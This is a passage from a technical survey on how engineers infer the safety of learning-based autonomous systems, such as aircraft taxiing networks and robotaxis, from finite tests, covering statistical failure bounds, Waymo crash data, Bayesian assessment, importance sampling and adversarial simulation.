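# Generalising Verified Performance from Finite Tests to Unseen Scenarios in Learning-Based Autonomous Systems

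## What is inferred, and from what

A learning-based autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions and has at least one component, such as perception or control, learned from data. Self-driving cars, delivery drones and household robots are examples. Developers can test such a system in only finitely many situations before release, and it will meet others in use. Anyone who vouches for it therefore infers its performance in untested situations from its performance in tested ones. Engineers support that inference with statistical bounds, simulation, measures of how much the tests cover, formal models and checks during operation. Each of these methods relies on an assumption about how untested situations relate to tested ones.

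### The closed loop

Several research groups have studied the same example, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested it in a flight simulator. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built a mathematical model of it. The system repeats four steps:

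1. A camera on the aircraft takes a picture of the ground ahead.
2. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates two numbers from the picture: the cross-track error, which is the distance in metres from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the line.
3. A controller, written by hand in the ordinary way, turns the two estimates into a steering command.
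4. The aircraft moves to a new position, and the camera takes the next picture from there.

If *s* is the true position and heading, *c* the camera, *p* the perception network, *g* the controller and *f* the physical dynamics, then the position and heading after one pass through the loop are *s*′ = *f*(*s*, *g*(*p*(*c*(*s*)))). The camera term is random because the same position and heading can produce different images as light and weather change.

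Because of the loop, the network's accuracy on a fixed set of pictures is a poor guide to how the aircraft will behave. A wrong estimate leads to a wrong steering command, which can move the aircraft to a position where the next picture is harder to interpret. Small errors that are always in the same direction can carry the aircraft off the line, while larger errors that alternate in direction may cancel out. Fremont and colleagues also used the loop to find the cause of failures. They repeated runs in which the aircraft had failed, replacing TaxiNet's estimates with the true values. Every run then succeeded, so the network's errors accounted for all of those failures.

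### Scenarios, specifications and probabilities

A *scenario* is a situation in which the system runs for a limited time, described by its surroundings, other actors, conditions and starting state. Fremont and colleagues described each scenario with six values: the aircraft's starting position in two dimensions, its orientation, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. They let the system steer for 30 seconds in each scenario.

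A *specification* is a precise statement of what counts as success or failure in a run. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define a failure as any violation of the specification. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. For runs that began off the line, Fremont and colleagues relaxed this to require that the aircraft come within 1.5 metres during the first 10 seconds and stay there. Păsăreanu and colleagues used limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees, taken from the dimensions of a taxiway. An aircraft that drifts 3 metres off the line violates Boeing's requirement but satisfies the 8-metre limit, so a failure rate means little unless the reader knows which specification was used.

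Writing a specification can be hard in itself. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, give the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Software that builds a controller automatically from this requirement reports that no such controller exists, because nobody has specified that walls cannot move and hit the robot.

The *environment distribution* gives the probability of each kind of scenario occurring, in testing or in use. In the one Fremont and colleagues specified, the time of day was equally likely to be anything from 6 am to 6 pm. The probability of no rain was 2/3, and otherwise there was a random amount of rain under a suitable cloud type. The aircraft started up to 8 metres to either side of the line, up to 2,000 metres along the runway and up to 30 degrees off course.

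The *failure probability* is the chance that a run drawn from a stated environment distribution violates the specification. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the relaxed requirement 55.2% of the time, so the estimated failure probability is about 45%. It left the runway in 9.1% of runs. These figures depend on the distribution as well as the system. The network did well in the late morning and failed consistently in the early morning, so a distribution with more late-morning runs would have produced a lower failure probability for the same aircraft.

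An *operational design domain* is the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as road types, weather and speeds. It specifies which scenarios count, while the environment distribution also specifies how often each occurs. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that safety results based on a recorded dataset hold only while the system stays within a narrow operational design domain.

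### Why nobody can test every case

If an engineer describes scenarios by ten conditions and allows each only five values, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, cases. At 30 seconds each, running every case once takes a little over nine years of continuous operation. Adding two more conditions with five values each raises that to about 232 years. One run per case is also not enough, because sensor readings vary and the system can succeed on one run of a case and fail on the next.

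Physical trials are slower still. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm while varying only object position, table height and camera viewpoint. They needed 2,331 real trials over three tasks, with more than 700 per task. They note that evaluations in the research literature usually use fewer than 15 trials per task.

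Five values per condition is also a simplification, because light, fog and distance vary continuously. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained small networks to steer a simulated car. One of their routes had 133 camera positions, and ten strengths of disturbance at each would make 10¹³³ combinations. A check confined to the captured conditions found nothing wrong with one network, although that network's worst steering deviation occurred at an intermediate strength. All their evidence comes from one simulator, and they call part of it preliminary, but the gap doesn't depend on that evidence, because a finite list of settings leaves out almost all of a continuous range.

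### Three inferences

To say that a system's tested performance "generalises" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

The most modest inference is to more cases from the same source. Fremont and colleagues drew their runs at random from one distribution, so they can predict how often further runs from that distribution will fail. This prediction requires the runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability stays the same when their order changes, so the next run is statistically like the tested ones. Independent draws from a fixed distribution meet this condition. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that their pictures are drawn this way, and leave relaxing the assumption to future research. The assumption fails under *distribution shift*, a difference between the environment distribution in testing and the one in use. Ordinary changes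 can cause such a shift, such as an airport scheduling more early-morning departures than the tests included.

A more ambitious inference extends results to new combinations of known conditions. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet estimated heading correctly for 91.25% of bright pictures but only 53.87% of dark ones. They modelled each lighting condition from its own recordings, then calculated a bound on the probability of error for bright and dark stretches in any order, including unrecorded orders. This inference relies on an assumption about how the conditions combine, in this case that the network's errors depend only on the aircraft's current state and the current lighting. Random sampling cannot justify the inference because the sample contains no unrecorded sequences.

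The inference that goes furthest beyond the tests is to kinds of conditions they never included. TaxiNet performed much the same along the whole runway except at about 1,350 to 1,500 metres, where a second runway crosses it and hides the painted markings. There the aircraft veered off completely. Tests that all started in the first kilometre would have shown steady performance and missed the failure at the crossing. Learned systems often do badly in such conditions, and even when they cope, the earlier tests gave no grounds for predicting it. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which covers systems that learn by trial and error, finds no reason to expect standard methods to cope with entirely unseen values, and ranks unseen combinations of seen values as easier. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), every robot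 policy had a low success rate when the objects themselves changed.

Whether an unseen scenario counts as a new combination or a new kind depends on how engineers choose to describe it. TaxiNet's performance fluctuated on clear afternoons, and Fremont and colleagues traced this to the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon and is much fainter under cloud. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. If a test programme consisted of clear mornings and cloudy afternoons, a clear afternoon would be described as a new combination of two familiar settings, even though its images would contain a strong, dark shadow that no earlier image had contained.

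### Statistical and worst-case guarantees

The methods also differ in the form of their results. A *statistical guarantee* is an upper bound on the failure probability at a stated confidence level, for example "at most 1%, with 95% confidence". The *confidence level* is the minimum proportion of repeated test samples for which the procedure would give a correct bound in the long run. For 95% confidence, this means Pr(*p* ≤ *U*) ≥ 0.95, where *p* is the fixed but unknown failure probability and *U* is the bound, which varies with the sample.

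A *worst-case guarantee* is a non-probabilistic claim that the run satisfies the specification for every scenario *x* in a defined set *X*.

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate the probability that the taxiing aircraft ever reaches an error state, with a confidence interval around it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead removes the camera and the network from the analysis, allows any estimate in their place, and works out which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe. The aircraft is then certain to be safe within the model, provided that the real network produces only those sequences.

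Neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose an aircraft starts at a random point along a 2,000-metre runway, and the system always fails if that point is within one particular 2-metre stretch and never fails otherwise. Its failure probability is 0.1%, which may satisfy a statistical target even though the system fails every time on that stretch. Similarly, after Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet, the best general-purpose version left the runway in 0.6% of runs instead of 9.1%, but it still handled the runway crossing badly.

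A worst-case guarantee applies only to the set of inputs it covers. Ghalan and colleagues took pairs of simulated pictures from identical camera positions, one clear and one in fog, at night or in low sun, and let *X* contain every blend between the two. They then calculated the range of the network's steering output over all of those blends and compared it with the largest deviation that would keep the car in its lane, about 0.84 degrees. Rain is outside the set because the simulator draws it with a random element that a blend of two pictures cannot represent. The calculated range is certain to contain the network's output for every blend, but the car's path is not guaranteed, because the comparison with the lane also depends on an estimate of how long a steering error persists, which they fitted on one simulated highway.

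The two forms can be combined. If no failure occurs anywhere in *X*, and scenarios in use fall outside *X* with probability *q*, then the failure probability is at most *q*. But *q* depends on the environment distribution in use, so no proof about the network can establish it.

### The problem as researchers state it

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) is a consensus paper by a working group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It describes the difficulty of "unknown unknowns", features of the real environment that nobody anticipated or understood at design time. Engineers cannot model what they do not know about, so they rely on expectations of what might happen. The group also wants methods that detect when a model no longer reflects the system or surroundings it represents. A monitor may detect that a vehicle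 has left its operating conditions, but the group finds that existing monitoring methods were not designed to detect that the description of those conditions was wrong. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety* (2026) starts from a similar concern, that the operating environment may be underspecified, or even unknown, when the system is designed.

In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report on a workshop of academic and industrial specialists, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) ask how many tests are enough and what meaningful *coverage* would be. Coverage measures how much of a defined space of scenarios the tests have exercised. Their clearest examples of success are robots in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can limit both the tasks and the surroundings. Elsewhere, they see no guarantee that the data behind a performance figure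 represent the world in which the system will operate, and they note that a dataset may lack pedestrians with umbrellas or new types of road furniture.

When unseen cases come from the same source as the tests, the number of tests needed depends on the failure probability and confidence level that a developer or regulator demands. There is no general number for conditions of a kind never recorded, because further tests from the same source provide no information about them.

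## Bounding a failure rate by counting trials

The most direct way to generalise from tests is to count runs and failures. If the system stays the same throughout, and every run, tested or future, is an independent draw from one environment distribution, the counts give an upper bound on the failure probability. The calculation does not require a model of the system or an understanding of why it fails.

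### No failures in *n* runs

If the failure probability is *p*, a single run succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound at 95% confidence is the value of *p* for which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Any larger *p* would make a clean record even less likely. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

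After 300 clean runs, the exact bound is 0.99%, and the rule of three gives 1%. The true failure rate may be much lower, but 300 clean runs are too few to establish that, because a system that fails in 0.5% of runs would still complete 300 without a failure about 22% of the time.

Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many clean runs. A bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000, and a bound of one in a million needs about 3 million. Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra runs. At 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/*n*, so a 1% bound needs about 460 clean runs instead of 300.

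### A few failures

If *k* of the *n* runs fail, the calculation uses the chance of seeing *k* failures or fewer. The bound is the value of *p* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05, summing over *i* from 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* runs fail. One failure in 300 runs gives a bound of 1.57%, two give 2.08% and three give 2.56%. A developer who needs a 1% bound can reach it with 299 clean runs, but needs 473 runs if one of them fails and 628 if two do.

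The same calculation also gives a lower limit. The exact two-sided interval, called the Clopper–Pearson interval, allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Three failures in 300 runs give an estimated failure rate of 1% and an interval from 0.21% to 2.89%.

These figures hold only if the testers fix the number of runs beforehand and count every failure. A team that restarts the count after each failure will eventually record 300 clean runs in a row, even if the system fails 2% of the time.

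### How many miles to match a human driver

The best-known use of this calculation concerns self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, treated each mile as a run and each death as a failure. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *p* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

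"Driving to Safety" (2016) describes a hypothetical fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take about 12.5 years to complete the required distance. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they allow for no deaths and show only that the cars are no worse than people. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer than people takes far more. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' death rate were 20% below the human rate, 5 billion miles would give an even chance of demonstrating the difference at 95% confidence. An 80% chance would take more than 11 billion miles, which the imagined fleet would need 518 years to drive.

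The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are less certain. One crash can kill several people, so deaths are not independent events. The fatality rate for human drivers also changes over time. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives about 1.34 for 2022. Using the 2022 rate would lower the minimum to about 224 million miles.

Less severe outcomes are much easier to test because they are more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system matches them.

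### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same cities, counting crashes regardless of fault. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences, with rounding.

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
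|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

This mileage is enough to show that Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than the human benchmark. Waymo had 183 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles, with a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 0.78. The human benchmark is 3.77 per million miles, which includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6, still more than three times Waymo's rate.

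Other studies found similar results. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Waymo researchers had already found an 80% lower injury-crash rate after 7.1 million miles. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes.

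The result for serious injuries is also clear, even though there were only three such crashes. The upper end of the exact interval for a count of three is about 8.8, far below the 58 crashes expected of human drivers.

Waymo says that it has driven too few miles for a statistical test of fatal crashes, which it does not report separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over the same distance. Even a record without any deaths would therefore fall just short of 95% confidence that Waymo's death rate is lower, and if any of the three serious crashes was fatal, the record would fall far short. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, since it has few freeway miles.

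The evidence for particular kinds of crash can also be weaker than the totals suggest. Waymo had 15 injury crashes in collisions at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. In front-to-rear collisions, it had 88 injury crashes compared with an expected 169, a reduction of only 48%. It had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment compared with an expected 13, a difference too small to rule out chance.

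None of this contradicts Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion that developers could not prove safety by test-driving *before* release, because Waymo accumulated these miles while already running a public ride service.

### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Aviation targets are much stricter. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine running continuously.

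Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different calculation. They treated the failure rate as constant but unknown and started with almost no belief about its value. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that the software survives another *t* hours is then

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so 1,000 hours of operation without failure support only a 50% chance of another 1,000. To support a 50% chance of surviving 10⁹ hours, the system must first run for 10⁹ hours without failure.

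They also considered other evidence that engineers might offer, and found each kind too weak to close the gap:

- **A good record with earlier products.** If ten products of the same development method all met the target, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92%.
- **Finding and fixing faults.** In one command and control system, testers needed nearly 12 times as much running time to make the average time between failures less than four times as long. The common faults appear early, and the remaining ones are rare.
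- **Backup programs written by separate teams.** Some inputs are harder than others, so different programs tend to fail on the same ones.

Butler and Finelli of NASA also concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that statistical methods would require far too much testing. They too questioned the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

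This argument still partly applies to cars. At 25 miles per hour, the 2013 death rate for human driving was about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly 270 times the aviation limit. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would take about 11 million hours at that speed. That is nearly enough to test whether its cars match human drivers' death rate, but only about 1% of 10⁹ hours. Importance sampling, which makes rare failures more frequent in simulation, can reduce the number of runs needed if the simulator is accurate.

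### Adding confidence from before the tests

The one exception Littlewood and Strigini allowed is that an observer who already has strong, well-founded confidence in a system needs less evidence from tests. Strigini and several colleagues developed this idea into *conservative Bayesian inference*. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied it to self-driving cars, whose developers have results from simulation and from checks on backup systems before road testing begins.

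Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the tests. If the tests produce few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, and assessors can rarely justify one shape over another. The conservative method asks them for much less. If *X* is the unknown probability of a fatal event per mile, they state only that

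Pr(*X* ≤ *ε*) = *θ* and Pr(*X* ≥ *p*ₗ) = 1.

Here *ε* is the developers' target, *θ* is the assessor's confidence that the car already meets it, and *p*ₗ is a floor that no car could beat, for example because a tyre may burst at speed. Many prior distributions fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim that *X* is at most *p*. After *n* miles without a death, this worst case puts probability *θ* at *ε* and the rest at *p*, so the confidence is

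*C* = *θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues took the human death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ as *p* and a target 100 times lower as *ε*. If the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets the target, setting *C* to 0.95 gives

*n* = ln(19/9) / (*p* − *ε*) ≈ 69 million miles,

about a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With only 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

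Most of the reduction in required miles comes from the prior. The 69 million miles raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, and an assessor who began at 95% would need none. Kalra and Paddock's 95% is how often the procedure gives a correct bound, whereas the Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief about this car. In a 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the method's developers acknowledged that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on prior confidence.

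For a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, one death raises the method's requirement to 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion if the assessor starts with every failure rate equally likely. The worst-case prior now puts the favourable 90% at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, where a death would be almost impossible, so the death counts heavily against the favourable case. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the original target *ε*, however many failure-free miles are driven.

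### Software updates, shared conditions and chosen cities

A bound applies only to the software version that produced the runs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore accepts test results as evidence for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version. Waymo's total mileage combines many releases. The company says that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for a useful comparison, and it assesses each new release by a separate process.

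The 82% reduction is therefore an average over past releases and could obscure a fault in the newest one. If an update doubled the injury-crash rate, the next 5 million miles would produce about seven injury crashes instead of three or four, but the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, so earlier operation without failures gives little protection against one.

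Zhao and colleagues deal with updates by asking how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death:

- If the assessor is certain, the new version needs no further miles.
- At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million.
- At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed by itself.

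The last figure arises because the assessor had separate grounds for 90% confidence that the old version met the target, but has only a doubtful comparison with the old version as evidence for the new one.

Runs must also be independent. Shared circumstances, such as a storm, a power cut or a map error, can break this independence by causing problems for many cars on the same day. If runs come in groups of ten that always succeed or fail together, 300 clean runs count as only 30 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. Running the same program on every car in a fleet does not in itself break independence, because *p* is the failure probability of that program.

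Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for dependence between runs by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the previous run failed. If that probability were 90%, failures would come in clusters of ten on average, with long failure-free stretches between them. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% would then take roughly 3,000 runs without a failure instead of 300.

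The detail in the records matters too. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that record that a safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a hazard. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

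Finally, the miles come from places Waymo chose. Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles account for 89% of the total, and none of Waymo's five areas has much snow. Human injury-crash rates in these areas range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so conditions vary widely even within the record. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, they had 4% more.

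A fleet that enters a new city has little safety evidence from that city. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over its 8.6 million miles there. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have no serious crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. Miles from other cities help only if conditions are similar, and they don't bound the failure rate in road situations the fleet has never met.

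Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much evidence can carry over when conditions change. In their example, a car that has driven in a city in winter will now drive there in summer, when difficult scenarios fall from 14% of the total to 9%. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure are equivalent to about 120 in summer. Added to 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the winter scenarios raise confidence in a failure probability below 0.1% from 84.4% to 89.9%. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

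## Using simulation to estimate rare failures

Dangerous situations are rare on real roads, but engineers can make them common in a simulator. They can program other drivers to cut in more often, brake harder or run red lights, and then correct the crash count for how unusual this traffic is. This gives an estimate of the failure probability in normal simulated traffic. To find out whether the estimate holds on real roads, engineers have to compare the simulator with real trials.

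### Importance sampling

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* under the environment distribution of interest. Engineers choose a second distribution, *q*(*x*), called the proposal, in which dangerous scenarios are more frequent. They draw *n* scenarios from *q*, run the system in each one and calculate

*P̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *F*(*xᵢ*) *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*),

where *F*(*x*) is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it succeeds. The ratio *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) is the weight of the run. If the proposal produces a scenario 1,000 times as often as normal traffic does, a failure in that scenario counts as one thousandth of a failure.

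This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repeated experiments equals the true failure probability *P*, if two conditions hold. The proposal must give some probability to every scenario in which the system could fail, and the engineers must be able to calculate the weights, which requires a model of how often each scenario occurs in normal use.

Suppose that a system fails once in a million runs. In plain simulation, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of *P*, is √((1 − *P*)/(*nP*)). A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100/*P*, or 100 million runs, of which about 100 will fail. Now suppose that a proposal raises the failure rate to 10% and that every failing scenario has the same weight, 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001. The engineers only have to estimate a 10% failure rate to within a tenth of its value, which takes

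*n* = 0.9/(0.1 × 0.1²) = 900 runs.

They then multiply the observed failure rate by 0.00001.

In theory, an even better proposal would produce only failing scenarios, in proportion to how often they normally occur. Every run would then have a weight of exactly *P*, so one run would be enough. But constructing this proposal requires already knowing *P*, so engineers use approximations. The weights then vary from one failure to the next, and the more they vary, the more runs engineers need.

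A poor proposal can also produce an answer that is wrong but looks precise. Suppose half of the one-in-a-million failures involve cars cutting in and half involve pedestrians stepping out from behind vans. The proposal makes cut-in failures happen in 10% of runs but pedestrian failures in only one in 10 million. More than 99.9% of 900-run experiments would then contain no pedestrian failure and would give about half the true failure probability, with an apparent error of about 10%. The method is still unbiased because the rare experiment that did include a pedestrian failure would give an estimate more than 5,000 times too high, which offsets the usual underestimates on average.

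Long scenarios cause a further difficulty because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for every action that the other road users take. If the ratio at each time step is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, it averages 1, but the average square of the product after 100 steps is about 5 billion. A few runs with enormous weights would then dominate the estimate.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

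Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, reduced this problem by changing very little of the traffic. Nearly all vehicles in their simulator behaved as in recorded human driving. At dangerous moments, a neural network set the probability that the most threatening vehicle would make an adversarial manoeuvre, such as cutting in. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, adjusting its behaviour by trial and error to increase a numerical reward that was higher when the crash estimate had less variance.

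Ordinary reinforcement learning did not work well because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the network nothing to learn from. Feng and colleagues discarded those moments and joined the dangerous ones together, hence the name "dense" reinforcement learning. In their basic experiment, on 400 metres of two-lane highway, they discarded 99.8% of the time steps.

The car under test crashed in about one run in 6.3 million in normal simulated traffic and about one in 310 in the trained traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence required 190 million runs in normal traffic, but an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic. If all the crashes had carried equal weight, about 9,400 runs would have been enough, so uneven weights made the test roughly ten times as long.

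One of their comparisons shows how easily such an estimate can go wrong. When they collected training data with the same network they were training, crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress. But simulations with the resulting traffic underestimated the car's crash rate. They detected the error because they had run more than 200 million normal simulations for comparison, which importance sampling is meant to make unnecessary.

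Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks in Michigan while its software received the positions of virtual vehicles. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that normal traffic would have required more than 20 million. The traffic model covered the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not weather.

Several of the same researchers have since proposed an independent safety test based on the method. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how they made simulated human drivers crash at realistic rates. Recorded driving contains too few crashes to learn from, so they gave each simulated driver a small chance of briefly failing to notice a nearby vehicle. They then adjusted the probabilities of different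 errors until the mix of crash types resembled real crash statistics.

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), reports 2.93 crashes per million miles among the simulated human drivers, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The rates agree partly because the researchers tuned the simulation to crash statistics. The comparison also covers only human drivers, so it provides no evidence that the automated car behaves the same way in the simulator as on a road.

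Liu and colleagues tested a car running Autoware.Universe, a free self-driving program. After about 3,500 simulated laps of a test site, they estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. This result is weak evidence of how the method performs on very rare failures, because at that crash rate about 10,000 miles of plain simulation would have given an estimate to within 30%.

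The laps also exposed specific faults. On one lap, the car stopped permanently in a small roundabout after another vehicle edged towards it, and Autoware's developers corrected the fault. On another, the car stopped in the middle of a junction to let a crossing vehicle pass, because its prediction software ignored the red light facing that vehicle.

The researchers bypassed the perception software and gave the car the true positions of surrounding objects. Their crash rate therefore excludes any crash caused by a missed or misjudged object. They name unrealistic sensor data and unrealistic human behaviour as the two main sources of error in such tests.

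### Searching for failures

Engineers who only want to find failures can search for them directly. In *adaptive stress testing*, a reinforcement learning program chooses disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements or errors in a sensor reading. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for improbable disturbances, so the search favours failures likely to occur in practice.

A successful search produces a counterexample, which proves that the system can fail. The counterexample can also give a lower limit on the failure probability. If a cut-in and a hard brake are enough to cause a crash, and they occur together in one run in 10 million, the system fails at least that often. But the search provides no upper limit. The program selects scenarios that seem promising, and the probability of selecting each one is unknown, so engineers cannot calculate the weights needed for importance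 sampling.

An unsuccessful search proves even less, because the search program may be at fault. Feng and colleagues had two programs try to make a car crash by controlling the eight nearest vehicles. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, while the dense version found many crashes. An engineer who had tried only the ordinary version might have concluded that the car was safe.

Searches can also find crashes that would never happen because no human drives the way they require. The CrashSim system in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) addresses this by retrieving records of real crashes that resemble the current scene and using them to guide the simulated drivers. Deciding when to stop testing is another open problem. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes a loop in which a language model turns each drone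 failure into new test scenarios, but it has no rule yet for deciding when the evidence is sufficient.

### Splitting a rare failure into stages

*Splitting* also directs simulation towards failures, but it does produce a probability. Engineers define a series of stages on the way to a failure, such as a gap between two cars of 20 metres, then 10, then 5, then zero. They start many runs and keep those that reach the first stage. From that point they make copies of the surviving runs and continue each copy with new random events, repeating the process at every stage. The failure probability is the product of the proportions that pass each stage:

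*P* = *P*(stage 1) × *P*(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × *P*(failure | last stage).

If there are six stages and one run in ten passes each stage, the failure probability is one in a million. Under ideal conditions, with the stages statistically independent, about 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in total, would give a relative error of 10%. Plain simulation would need about 100 million runs for the same error.

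Unlike importance sampling, splitting leaves the behaviour of the traffic unchanged, so it needs no weights to correct for altered actions. It mainly needs a simulator that can restart from any moment and a measure that shows when failure is getting closer. The distance to the car ahead gives early warning of many rear-end crashes, but not of a failure that begins when the perception software suddenly stops detecting a cyclist at the side of the road. In that case, splitting would be little better than plain simulation. *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022) lists a version that sets the stages automatically among the methods researchers have used to stress-test automated driving.

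### Extrapolating from the worst results

Sometimes a test contains no failures, but some runs come closer to failing than others. If the worst results follow a regular pattern, engineers can extend the pattern to estimate what would happen in many more runs.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) develops such a method for language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model that refuses a harmful request may still have a tiny probability of complying if a user sends the same request again. The researchers calculated this probability for each request in a small test set, then forecast the highest probability in a set up to several hundred times as large.

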